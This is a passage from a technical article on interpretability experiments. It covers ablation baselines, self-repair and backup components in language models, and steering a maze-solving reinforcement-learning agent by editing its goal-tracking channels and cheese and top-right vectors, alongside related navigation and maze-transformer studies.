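| Edited mouse missed it | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Zeroing the channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from about 40% to 52%. The published cells sum to 98%, so the gain could be from about 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on where the missing 2% belongs.

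The experimenter ran each maze with and without the edit, so the table also shows changes in both directions that partly cancel out in the average. With the edit, the mouse reached the cheese in 27% of the mazes where it had missed it without the edit (15.7 out of 57.9), and missed it in 9% of those where it had reached it (3.5 out of 40.1). Channel 121 was therefore necessary for many of the failures and a few of the successes. The balance might well be reversed in mazes with the cheese higher up.

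The experimenter also zeroed 16 channels at once, chosen because they seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. In the one maze shown, this changed many action probabilities, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The study concludes that the information is spread over many channels. That is plausible, but the ten strongest channels include some for each direction, so zeroing them may have weakened the pull of both the cheese and the corner.

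### Why zero can be a poor baseline

Zero is a reasonable replacement for channel 121, which is often near zero anyway. Other channels in the same layer never get there. Channel 7, for instance, ranges from about 20 to 55. (It is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel with the same number, which is in an earlier layer.)

A formula from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, shows how much this matters. Suppose a channel has the value a on the current input and a′ on a matched input of the opposite kind. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the channel to v then amounts to a dose of

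$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the channel unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither kind of input, and a dose of −1 replaces its value with the opposite one.

Channel 121 summed to about 36 when the way led up and averaged about 4 otherwise. Zeroing it when the way led up is a dose of 2 × 20 / (−32) = −1.25, which is close to swapping in a value from a maze where the way does not lead up. If channel 7 were at 50 and would be at 30 in the opposite case, zeroing it would be a dose of 2 × 40 / (−20) = −4. That would do far more than remove the signal, because it would push the channel four times as far past the midpoint as the opposite case would.

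Averaging usually comes closer to a dose of 0, but only over many inputs. On any one input the dose can still be large, especially if the two values are close together.

The author acknowledges that zeroing makes little sense for such channels, so the 16-channel test is not very good. The result suggests that the remaining channels can guide the mouse to the cheese, but it can't show how much the 16 normally contribute.

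### When later layers make up for the loss

Even with a well-chosen replacement, a removal test can give a false negative, in which removing a representation changes nothing although the network was using it. One cause is redundancy. Removing one block from a network with shortcuts around its layers, like the maze network, usually does little harm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed blocks in pairs and groups from an image-processing model with such shortcuts, and found that the other blocks partly compensated. How much they compensated depended on what the missing block had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

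The other cause is self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their output after a removal and restore some of what was lost. Most of the evidence comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts asking for facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They resampled the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. In their main example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some later layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

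McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model. A component x normally equals the input u, and a later component f adds to it:

$$y=x+f(x,u)$$

Suppose the output is y = x + f, where f depends on x. If f is always −x, it cancels x and y is always 0. If f is 0 when x = u but becomes u when x is set to 0, y is u either way. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, although x contributes nothing to the output in the first case and supplies all of it in the second.

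Repair is usually only partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested several models on ordinary text. It removed one attention head (a unit of an attention layer) at a time by replacing the head's output with its output on different text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

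Part of this repair, perhaps 30%, came from a step that rescales the activations according to their overall size. Removing the head made the overall size smaller, so the rescaling amplified what remained. Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If the head contributes x and a later neuron contributes −0.7x, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 0.3x.

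*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, even when nobody has removed anything. It may therefore be misleading to think of self-repair as a response to damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea directly in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict, varied the dose on them, and measured the contributions of later components. A backup that switched on only after a loss would contribute a constant amount at first and then abruptly more. Instead, 68 of the 81 components they examined changed roughly in a straight line:

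$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

For 52 of them, γ was negative. These components counteracted the main neurons in the intact model, and counteracted them less as the signal weakened. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the experiment covered only one task and only components linked to words for truth or falsity.

The false negative is the same whichever account is right, but the accounts differ on dormancy. A component that cancels part of a signal is active all along, whereas a true backup affects behaviour only after the removal.

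### Steering instead, or removing several carriers together

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, conclude that steering is the better test. They used thousands of "features", directions in the activations learned by a separate network, to study how the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its usual assistant persona and the characters it plays. They argue that ablating a single feature can fail because several features may share one concept, and because the model can recover the same information from other positions in the text. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. Steering adds signal, so its effect can appear even if other features carry the same concept. They steered in both directions at twice each feature's peak activation, and acknowledge that this takes the model off-distribution.

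Removal tests can give false negatives, but steering tests only sufficiency, so it can't distinguish a redundant signal from a dormant one. If removing one representation changes nothing because others carry the same signal, the obvious remedy is to remove them all together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference backup heads can make. When GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John, three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backups. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 points. Removing the three main heads reduced the lead by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls the backups dormant,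 but "partly active" would be more accurate because they were already contributing 0.57 before the main heads were removed.

Joint removal requires a list of carriers, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Eleven channels alone have 2,047 possible combinations. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set S and measure the effect of removing each further component u twice, once from the intact network and once with S already gone. If z stands for the output scores after the removals in its subscript, the growth in the effect is

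$$\text{growth}(u)=\bigl\|z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\bigr\|^2-\bigl\|z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}\bigr\|^2$$

averaged over inputs, with more weight on words the model considers likely. A backup scores high because its removal matters much more once S is gone. They also prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same local influence on the output and the same lack of effect when removed singly. Tests of single components in the intact network can't tell such a pair apart.

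Ranking heads by growth placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing the wrong three heads, chosen to do similar damage, reduced the 94% figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance. To confirm that the backups were doing the repair, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the backups at their original outputs, and the lead fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the main heads alone.

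Removing more components also makes accidental damage more likely. In some of the tests in *Refit the Probe*, the procedure removed 100 of a layer's 128 directions without fully erasing the information, and removing 100 random directions was destructive. If behaviour breaks after a large joint removal, the result is weak evidence unless a random removal of the same size leaves the behaviour intact.

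Resampling the eleven cheese-tracking channels together probably removed only part of the cheese information, since moving the real cheese redirects the mouse more effectively than editing all eleven does. An experimenter could instead overwrite all 128 channels with values from the same maze without cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector does nearly this, and it makes the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. But the later layers receive information only through these 128 channels, so overwriting them all is equivalent to removing the cheese from the picture. This would show that the mouse responds to the cheese, but not which channels matter. To find out which do, an experimenter could start by overwriting the eleven and add further channels in order of growth until the mouse behaves as if there were no cheese, comparing each step with overwriting the same number of random channels.

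## Driving the agent to a chosen square by editing its goal location

A removal test can show that behaviour depends on a representation, but not that the representation can cause that behaviour. To test that, an experimenter has to put a goal location into the network and see whether the mouse goes there. Mini and colleagues did this by changing one number in channel 55, one of the eleven cheese-tracking channels.

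### Setting one activation

Channel 55 normally has positive activations around the cheese and mostly negative ones elsewhere. The edit imitates cheese on a square that has none:

1. Choose a target square on the 25×25 maze grid.
2. Find the matching position on the channel's 16×16 grid. Column 20 and row 17 of the maze, for example, become column 13 and row 11 of the channel.
3. Give the network the maze image and run it as far as the layer that contains channel 55.
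4. Set the activation at that position to +5.5 and leave the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone.
5. Run the remaining layers to get the action probabilities, and move the mouse.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the new image until the episode ends.

The experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step because the network has no memory. The edited position stays the same because the image always shows the whole maze from the same viewpoint. The edit therefore specifies only a place, and the later layers still have to compute from the walls which way the mouse should turn.

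The targeting is slightly imprecise because neighbouring squares sometimes share an activation. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by hand after trying a range of values on one maze. This is about nine times the activation that real cheese produces in the channel. They also replaced the channel's activations with −0.2 everywhere except at the target, and the mouse behaved much as before. The effect therefore seems to come from the high value at the target, not from its combination with the channel's other activations.

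In three published examples, the mouse went to the target region and ignored real cheese elsewhere in the maze, but in a fourth it didn't go to the target. When Mini and colleagues applied the same edits to other mazes of the same size, the mouse often carried on to the top right, and in some mazes its most probable path didn't change.

### Why remove the cheese first?

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese when they measured the effect over many mazes. They did this to reduce variance, but it also makes the experiment a better test of sufficiency, because the probability of sufficiency concerns cases where the signal and the behaviour are both already absent. If there is cheese in the maze, the cheese-tracking channels already contain a location, and the edit adds a second one. The real cheese could then explain why a mouse ignores the target, or why it turns towards it when both lie along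 the same branch.

Even with the cheese removed, the mouse may reach the target square without the edit. The unedited mouse usually heads for the top-right corner, so it will walk through any target on that route. A high score for such a square is therefore no evidence that the edit did anything, and each score needs to be compared with the unedited mouse's score for the same square.

The mouse is also still drawn to the corner, so the experiment tests whether a cheese signal can redirect a mouse that already has another goal. This is harder than directing one with no other goal.

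### The normalised path probability

Mini and colleagues scored each target by how probable the network made the direct route to it. If the shortest path to the target takes t steps, and $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_t$ are the probabilities of the correct action at each step, the score is

$$\text{score}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_t)^{1/t}$$

This geometric mean is the normalised path probability. Suppose the target is four steps away and the network gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse walks straight to the target 32.4% of the time. The normalised path probability is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75.

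Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. With a probability of 0.9 at each step, the score is 0.9 for both a four-step and a forty-step path, although the chance of completing the path without a wrong move falls from 66% to 1.5%.

However, the score can stay high on a long path even when the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at a fork. If the mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.99 at every step of a 30-step path except one fork, where the probability is 0.05, the score is still 0.90. The score also doesn't require the mouse to stop at the target, so passing through it on the way to the corner counts as much as heading for the target.

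### One channel, eleven channels and real cheese

When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone on 13×13 mazes, the score averaged over all open squares was 0.647. Setting the matching activation in all eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695. These scores are not success rates, since on a ten-step path 0.647 corresponds to a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 to a 2.6% chance.

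Mini and colleagues show the unedited network's scores in a heatmap but give no average, so it is unclear how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit. In the heatmap, squares near the route to the top-right corner score highly without any edit. A comparison across 100 mazes provides better evidence. For each square, they divided the edited network's score by the unedited network's score. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner, so the edit made the targets easier to reach.

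A third version of the edit set seven of the eleven channels to +2.3. This is a larger edit than setting all eleven to +1.0, both per channel and in total, but its results fell between those of the single-channel and eleven-channel edits. The four extra channels therefore seem to add something that a stronger edit to the other seven does not. This makes it less likely that the eleven-channel edit worked better than the single-channel edit simply because it changed more activations.

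Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. This is likely, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the edits are also a crude imitation of cheese: they change one activation in each channel, while real cheese changes a whole patch. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording all eleven channels with real cheese at the target and copying those activations into a run of the same maze without cheese. If the mouse still went to the target less reliably than with real cheese, other channels must be carrying part of the signal.

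An informal removal test supports the idea that other channels also carry the cheese's location. When the team set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened consistently but only slightly. Channel 55 can redirect the mouse when edited but makes little difference when removed, as one would expect if several channels carry the same information. The earlier toy circuits showed that a dormant signal can produce the same pair of results, but redundancy is the better explanation here because channel 55 is active whenever there is cheese in the maze and removing it had some effect.

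### Why distant targets are harder to reach

Success drops sharply as the target gets farther from the top-right path, the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score fell from about 0.9 for targets on this path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away.

Part of this decline comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose the mouse takes the correct action 95% of the time along the top-right path, but only 30% of the time on steps that lead away from it. For a target 20 steps from the start, the score is 0.71 if the last 5 steps lead away from the path, and 0.40 if the last 15 do. The edit is equally effective on each kind of step in both cases, but the target farther from the path requires more of the difficult steps.

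The ratio of edited to unedited scores was highest near the path and fell with distance from it, which suggests that the edit also becomes less effective further away. If the edit helped equally at every step away from the path, the ratio would grow with distance, because more of the steps would benefit. Maze size confounds this evidence, because very distant targets exist only in large mazes, where all the edits worked less well.

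If the edit works like real cheese, its effect should weaken at a distance, because real cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the top-right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the follow-up study that zeroed channel 121, suggests that the signal loses influence by the last convolutional layer, where channels often tracked the route to the top right instead. A location inserted at the eighth layer passes through the same later layers, so the mouse can still head for the corner, just as it can with real cheese.

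Partial success is therefore compatible with sufficiency, as long as the claim is limited to specified targets. If the mouse ignores both the edit and real cheese at a square, the failure is weak evidence against channel 55, because even the complete signal isn't enough there. If the mouse goes to real cheese at that square but ignores the edit, the edit must lack something that real cheese supplies. An average over all squares mixes these cases. It would be more informative to take the squares that the unedited mouse goes to only when they contain real cheese, and report the share that it also goes to under the edit.

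### An earlier experiment with a substituted goal

Five years earlier, researchers had redirected a navigation agent by changing its goal representation. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to track its position in an arena from its own movements. Some of its units developed regular, grid-like patterns of activity across the arena, like those of grid cells in mammals' brains. They then built this network into an agent that had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena. Each time the agent reached the goal, it received 10 points and reappeared somewhere else.

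The part of the agent that chose its actions received two sets of activations from the position-tracking network. One represented the agent's current position, and the other, the goal code, was a copy of the activations from the last time the agent had reached the goal. After the agent's sixth visit to the goal, Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code with activations recorded at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that place and circled it, although the goal was not there.

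The maze score doesn't capture the circling, which is useful evidence because an agent passing through the new location on its way elsewhere would not have stayed near it. The substituted code was also a pattern the network had produced itself, so the result didn't depend on unusually large activations.

Banino and colleagues also ran removal tests, but these are harder to interpret. An agent trained without a goal code did no better than a standard agent with no position-tracking network. This shows that the code helped the agent to learn the task, but not that an agent trained with the code would fail if it were taken away. For a more direct test, they trained an agent with a random 20% of the goal code's units silenced, changing the selection every 100 training steps so that the agent would learn to cope with missing units. They then silenced 25% of the units in the trained agent:

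| Units silenced | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| The most grid-like 25% | 126.1 |
| A random 25% | 152.5 |

The scores correspond to about 12.6 and 15.3 visits to the goal. The grid-like units evidently mattered more than a typical set of the same number of units. Banino and colleagues suggest that the difference was fairly small because the agent had learned to tolerate an incomplete code.

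The main difference from the maze experiment is that Banino and colleagues designed the goal code as an input. The agent learned how to use it, but they always knew where it was and what it was supposed to represent. Replacing it is closer to giving the agent a new instruction than to discovering a goal inside it. Nobody assigned a role to channel 55, so its effect on the mouse is stronger evidence that training can produce a goal representation which an experimenter can find and edit. (Whether the channel represents a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is remains a separate question.)

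### What counts as driving behaviour

An edit that changes the mouse's action at one square hasn't necessarily given the mouse a new destination. For example, raising an activation that favours moving right would also bring the mouse to some targets on the right. To distinguish a new destination from a push in one direction, an experimenter can start the mouse on different sides of the target. A mouse seeking the target should approach it from every side, and should follow the corridors even when they first lead away from it.

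The channel 55 experiment meets part of this standard. The same kind of edit attracted the mouse to many different squares, and the score covers every decision along each route. But every route began in the bottom-left corner, so the scores don't show whether the mouse would turn back if it started beyond the target, or find its way out if it started in a side branch.

Varying the target also matters because an edit can redirect an agent without specifying a location. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze research, reports that adding the same amount across an entire channel was enough to change which target an agent pursued.

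In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) steered an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets without getting them stuck. Using probes, they found directions in the agent's activations that represented which squares it would later step on, and from which side. They then tested 200 levels in which the agent could take a short route or a longer one. They added a "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. Their criterion for success was stricter, since they counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route.

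| Intervention in the last layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the longer route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the longer route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The experimenters specified only the first step of the new route and stopped adding the vector for that step once the agent had taken it, so the agent had to plan the rest itself. This is good evidence that the edit changed a plan and not just one action. However, the edit also suppressed the short route throughout the level, whereas Mini and colleagues left the attraction of the corner in place, and this difference may account for some of the higher success rate. The agent's goal of solving the level also stayed the same, so the experiment shows control over its route but not its destination.

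A less demanding check is to measure the choice and the quality of the route separately. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) used a small grid with two routes to the same goal, where the agent took the upper route 43% of the time. They first tried a steering vector made by subtracting the average activations on lower-route runs from those on upper-route runs, which changed the figure only slightly, to 41%. The agent had no memory, so its activations at the fork were identical whichever route it took. The vector could therefore only capture differences between the squares the agent reached afterwards, which resulted from the choice rather than causing it.

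They then built a vector from each activation's effect on the agent's action probabilities, giving more weight to actions that led to the desired route. This vector raised the share of upper-route runs to 82%, while the average path length rose only from 4.36 to 4.54, so the edit changed the agent's preference without making it wander. The maze experiment avoids the problem with the first vector because the cheese's location is visible before the mouse reaches the fork.

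Testing many starting positions also helps to separate redirection from damage. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents that receive a direction towards the goal as an input. Across 42 pairs of starting points and goals, each tested with four initial headings, a simulated vehicle reached the goal in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. A second task, in which a robot pushed a puck, makes it less likely that the reversed input simply broke the agent. Reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still made contact with the puck frequently, so it kept some of its skill.

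Recent methods can redirect much larger systems, but their success doesn't always reveal a goal representation. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026), a person clicks on an object in a robot's camera image, and the robot completes its task with that object instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen. One version of the method searches for a combination of steering directions that brings the robot's predicted movement close to the target. Because the search selects any combination that moves the robot to the right place, it could succeed without finding activations that represent the target. Mini and colleagues used no such search for the channel 55 edit. After settling on a strength, they changed only the position of one activation, and the network produced the route.

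## Vectors that work when added or when subtracted, but not both

Besides setting a chosen value at a chosen position in channel 55, Mini and colleagues steered the mouse with activations that the network had produced. They ran the network on two versions of the same maze, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and added or subtracted that difference while the mouse moved. The cheese vector was the change in activations from putting cheese in a maze, and the top-right vector was the change from opening a path to the extreme top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector usually made the mouse ignore the cheese, but adding it did nothing. The top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner when added and had no effect when subtracted.

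### Making the two vectors

To make a cheese vector, the experimenter puts the mouse on its starting square and runs the network twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without. Turner, one of Mini's co-authors, illustrates the next step with a layer of only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is

$$(1,3)-(0,2)=(1,1)$$

The real vector covers the whole layer. The experimenter makes a new one for each maze and applies it at every step, wherever the mouse is.

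The top-right vector came from an observation by another co-author, Peli Grietzer, that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when the furthest square it can reach there is close to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner took a maze in which walls blocked the extreme corner and made a copy with a path to it, leaving the mouse and the cheese where they were. The vector is the activations for the copy minus those for the original. The corner has to be reachable, since opening the corner square without a path to it did not work.

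### What the subtraction tests

At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector (1, 1) from the activations with cheese, (1, 3), leaves (0, 2), which is what the network computes without cheese. The remaining layers therefore trivially give the same output as they would for an empty maze.

Once the mouse has moved, the sum no longer has to work out. Suppose that at the decision square the activations are (2, 5) with cheese and (2, 3) without. Subtracting (1, 1) gives (1, 4), which matches neither. In general, let $a_c(s)$ and $a_0(s)$ be the activations with and without cheese when the mouse is on square s, and let $s_0$ be the starting square. Subtracting the cheese vector v gives

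$$a_c(s)-v=a_0(s)+\Bigl[\bigl(a_c(s)-a_0(s)\bigr)-\bigl(a_c(s_0)-a_0(s_0)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The leftover term in square brackets measures how much the cheese's effect on the activations depends on where the mouse is. If the mouse still behaves as though there were no cheese, either this term is small or it has little effect on the later layers' output.

The difficulty of this test depends on the distances in the maze. At this layer, cheese or a mouse in the middle of the image can affect at most a 10×10 block of each 16×16 channel, and the leftover can appear only where both have an effect. If the cheese is more than about 16 squares, across or up, from both the mouse and the starting square, the leftover is zero and the subtraction is as trivial as it was at the start. Only the largest mazes have room for this. In the others, the experiment could have failed, especially when the mouse was near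 the cheese.

### Results at decision squares

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Most of the lost probability went to moving towards the top-right corner, and the probability of other actions hardly changed.

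An edit could also stop the mouse from reaching the cheese by confusing it. To check for this, the team added random numbers of similar size to the same activations. In the example they published, this made the mouse's moves incoherent. With the cheese vector, the mouse still took a sensible route to a different place.

Adding the cheese vector did not appreciably change the probability of moving towards the cheese. The top-right vector showed the opposite pattern. Adding it raised the probability of moving towards the corner, but subtracting it did not lower it.

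### Where the vectors transfer

The cheese vector depends on where the cheese is, but the examples don't show it depending on the walls. Mini and colleagues took the vector from maze 0 and subtracted it in maze 795 (the numbers are the mazes' random seeds), which has different walls but cheese in the same place. The mouse ignored the cheese there too. A vector from one maze generally worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and otherwise usually did nothing. Two squares is little more than one position on the channel's grid, so the vector evidently represents a particular location. A vector representing a general desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

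The top-right vector transferred less predictably. Turner found that the vector from maze 0 drew the mouse to the corner in maze 2, but in maze 28 the mouse went up and then right and didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. This makes sense if the vector also marks a place in the image, because a small maze has a thick border of wall, so its top-right corner lies well inside the grid.

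Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the extreme top-right corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. This may be because they mostly change different parts of the grid when the cheese is far from the corner. However, this is not a strong test of whether the edits are independent, because both favour the corner over the cheese.

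Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after predicting with 80% confidence that it would work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on all of them except the n = 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese, so the edit had nothing to change. The n = 2 network was borderline because it rarely turned towards the cheese even without the edit. Turner judged success by looking at maps of the mouse's preferred moves, so the replication shows that the effect is common but doesn't measure its size in each network.

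### Why would only one sign work?

Mini and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry, and Turner writes, "I wish I knew why." The simplest suggestion is that the mouse already went for the cheese so often that the probability could not rise much further. This cannot be the full explanation. The median probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of about 4.9 in log-odds, and an equal rise would have taken it to 0.998. There was far more room in the mazes where the mouse had preferred the corner. If a limit was responsible, it must lie inside the network and not in the final probabilities.

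Such an internal limit is called saturation. Suppose the cheese signal has strength x, which is 0 without cheese and 1 with it, and the later layers respond to it as follows:

$$r(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

The response rises from 0 to 1 as x does, and is flat on either side. A network like this one can easily compute such a function, because its layers routinely replace negative numbers with zero. Let the top-right vector act on a second signal with the same response, which is 0 while the path to the corner is closed and 1 when it is open. All four results then follow:

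| Edit | Signal | Response | Observed effect at decision squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | Less cheese-seeking |
| Add cheese vector | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | None |
| Add top-right vector | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | More corner-seeking |
| Subtract top-right vector | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | None |

At the starting square, the two successful edits also give the activations of a possible maze, either one without the cheese or one with an open path to the corner. The two failed edits shift the activations by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the result need not match any maze; for example, no maze can contain the same piece of cheese twice.

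Turner's tests of different strengths also suggest a plateau. In maze 0, the top-right vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength, but multiplying it by 5 or 10 added little. Multiplying it by 20 made the mouse much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. An experimenter who tried only that strength might have concluded that the vector repels the mouse. Mini and colleagues also tried tuning the strength of both vectors and found no appreciable difference.

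This explanation has some difficulties. The mouse heads for the top right even when walls block the extreme corner, so it is already attracted to that region. Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of going to the corner. If so, subtracting it should have lowered that priority. Saturation can explain the failure only if the vector represents something narrower that was absent from the original mazes, such as an open route to the extreme corner. An isolated open square didn't work, which favours this narrower reading.

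The asymmetry also isn't universal. In the n = 6 network, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in maze 0, although subtracting it had much the same effect as in the n = 5 network. Perhaps the cheese signal in that network was still below its plateau, but one maze is too little evidence to tell. The choice of layer may matter as well. The team picked this layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one with the most interesting results. That procedure favours layers where subtraction works, and doesn't test whether addition might have worked at other layers.

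### The missing sufficiency test

Whatever the cause, the null result from adding the cheese vector in a maze with visible cheese shows that more of the signal does not produce more of the behaviour. The experiment does not test sufficiency, because the signal is already present.

The proper test is to add the cheese vector to a maze without cheese. Neither Mini and colleagues nor Turner report doing so. They also don't report the matching experiment for the other vector, which would be to subtract it in a maze that already has an open path to the extreme corner. They tried both signs of each vector, but from only one starting condition:

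| Starting condition | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese present | No effect | Less cheese-seeking |
| Cheese absent | Not reported | Not reported |
| Path to corner closed | More corner-seeking | No effect |
| Path to corner open | Not reported | Not reported |

There is reason to expect the cheese vector to pass. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$a_0(s)+v=a_c(s)-\Bigl[\bigl(a_c(s)-a_0(s)\bigr)-\bigl(a_c(s_0)-a_0(s_0)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

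Adding the vector in an empty maze therefore produces the activations for real cheese, except for the same leftover with its sign reversed. When the vector was subtracted, that leftover usually didn't disrupt the later layers. Edits to the eleven cheese-tracking channels also redirected the mouse in mazes without cheese. Both results give some reason to expect adding the vector to work, but it could still fail if the leftover matters when its sign is reversed.

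Saturation can be tested in mazes where the mouse takes a turning when there is cheese but passes it when there is none. If saturation is the explanation, adding the cheese vector in such a maze without cheese should make the mouse take the turning about as often as real cheese does, and doubling the vector should make little further difference. The test should exclude the starting square, where success is guaranteed. If the vector failed elsewhere, saturation could not be the explanation, because the signal would have started from zero.

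### Why subtraction is not a clean ablation

Subtraction gave a strong result, but it removes a fixed amount rather than whatever amount is present in the network. Mini and colleagues compared the subtraction with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse behaved the same way in both cases in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. They conclude that removing the cheese is a good but incomplete approximation of what the subtraction does.

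A fixed subtraction can also remove too much. In the n = 14 network, the edited mouse seemed to avoid the cheese slightly instead of ignoring it, and Turner suggests that a smaller multiple of the vector might have worked better. Avoidance suggests that the edit added its own signal. If the mouse then failed to reach the cheese, this would be weak evidence that it had needed the representation, because the edit might have driven it away.

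Making a new cheese vector at every square would eliminate the leftover, but this would be equivalent to removing the cheese from the picture. The fixed vector is more informative despite the leftover, because its success shows that the cheese adds roughly the same thing to this layer wherever the mouse is, so one vector can cancel it along most of the route.

### Switching maze connections on and off

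Adding and removing had asymmetric effects within a single maze network of a different kind. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each received a maze as a text list of the open connections between neighbouring squares, with a semicolon after each connection. The list was followed by the start and the target, and the model had to write out the path. The edits changed the model's record of the maze rather than its goal, but they tested necessity and sufficiency in the same way.

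To find that record, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked at the semicolons for features that showed whether a particular connection was in the list. They switched each feature on by setting it to the highest value it had taken in a small set of examples, or off by setting it to zero. An edit succeeded if the model's path changed as it should when that connection is added to the maze or removed from it. They ran 200 examples for each connection.

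Switching connections on generally worked better than switching them off. However, the two models, which the researchers nicknamed Terry and Stan, have to be considered separately:

| | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved without edits | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Features that encode a connection | One | Two |
| Switching a connection on | More effective than switching it off | Worked in 35% of cases |
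| Switching a connection off | Less effective | Always failed |

Stan's failures don't show whether it needed the features. To test removal, the researchers had to start from a maze with an extra connection, which made the text longer than any Stan had seen in training. Stan had learned a separate code for each position in the text and could not handle the additional positions, so it failed on these mazes for reasons unrelated to the edit. Terry encodes position in a way that copes better with longer texts, so the evidence for a real asymmetry comes from Terry.

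Writing an extra connection into the text made it too long for Stan. Switching on the corresponding feature added the connection without lengthening the text, and Stan sometimes planned a path through the new connection. An addition test can therefore reveal an ability that ordinary inputs would not.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Their method offers another explanation. To add a connection that wasn't in the list, they switched its feature on at every semicolon, because it had no semicolon of its own. A fully connected 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, so the added signal appeared in at least 24 places, whereas a real one normally appears in one. Removal could only take away that one, so it would be surprising if the two edits had been equally effective.

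Redundancy could also have weakened the effect of removing a feature. Switching off a feature at the semicolon leaves the names of the two connected squares in the text just before it, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from those names. These features are almost always exactly zero at semicolons that belong to other connections, so setting them to zero was probably not the problem, though it can be for some channels in the mouse's network.

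The strength of the addition also mattered. The additions mostly worked less well when the researchers set every feature to a fixed value of 10 instead of its own observed maximum. For one connection they illustrate, Terry's feature peaked at about 4.7, so 10 was more than twice its highest value in those examples.

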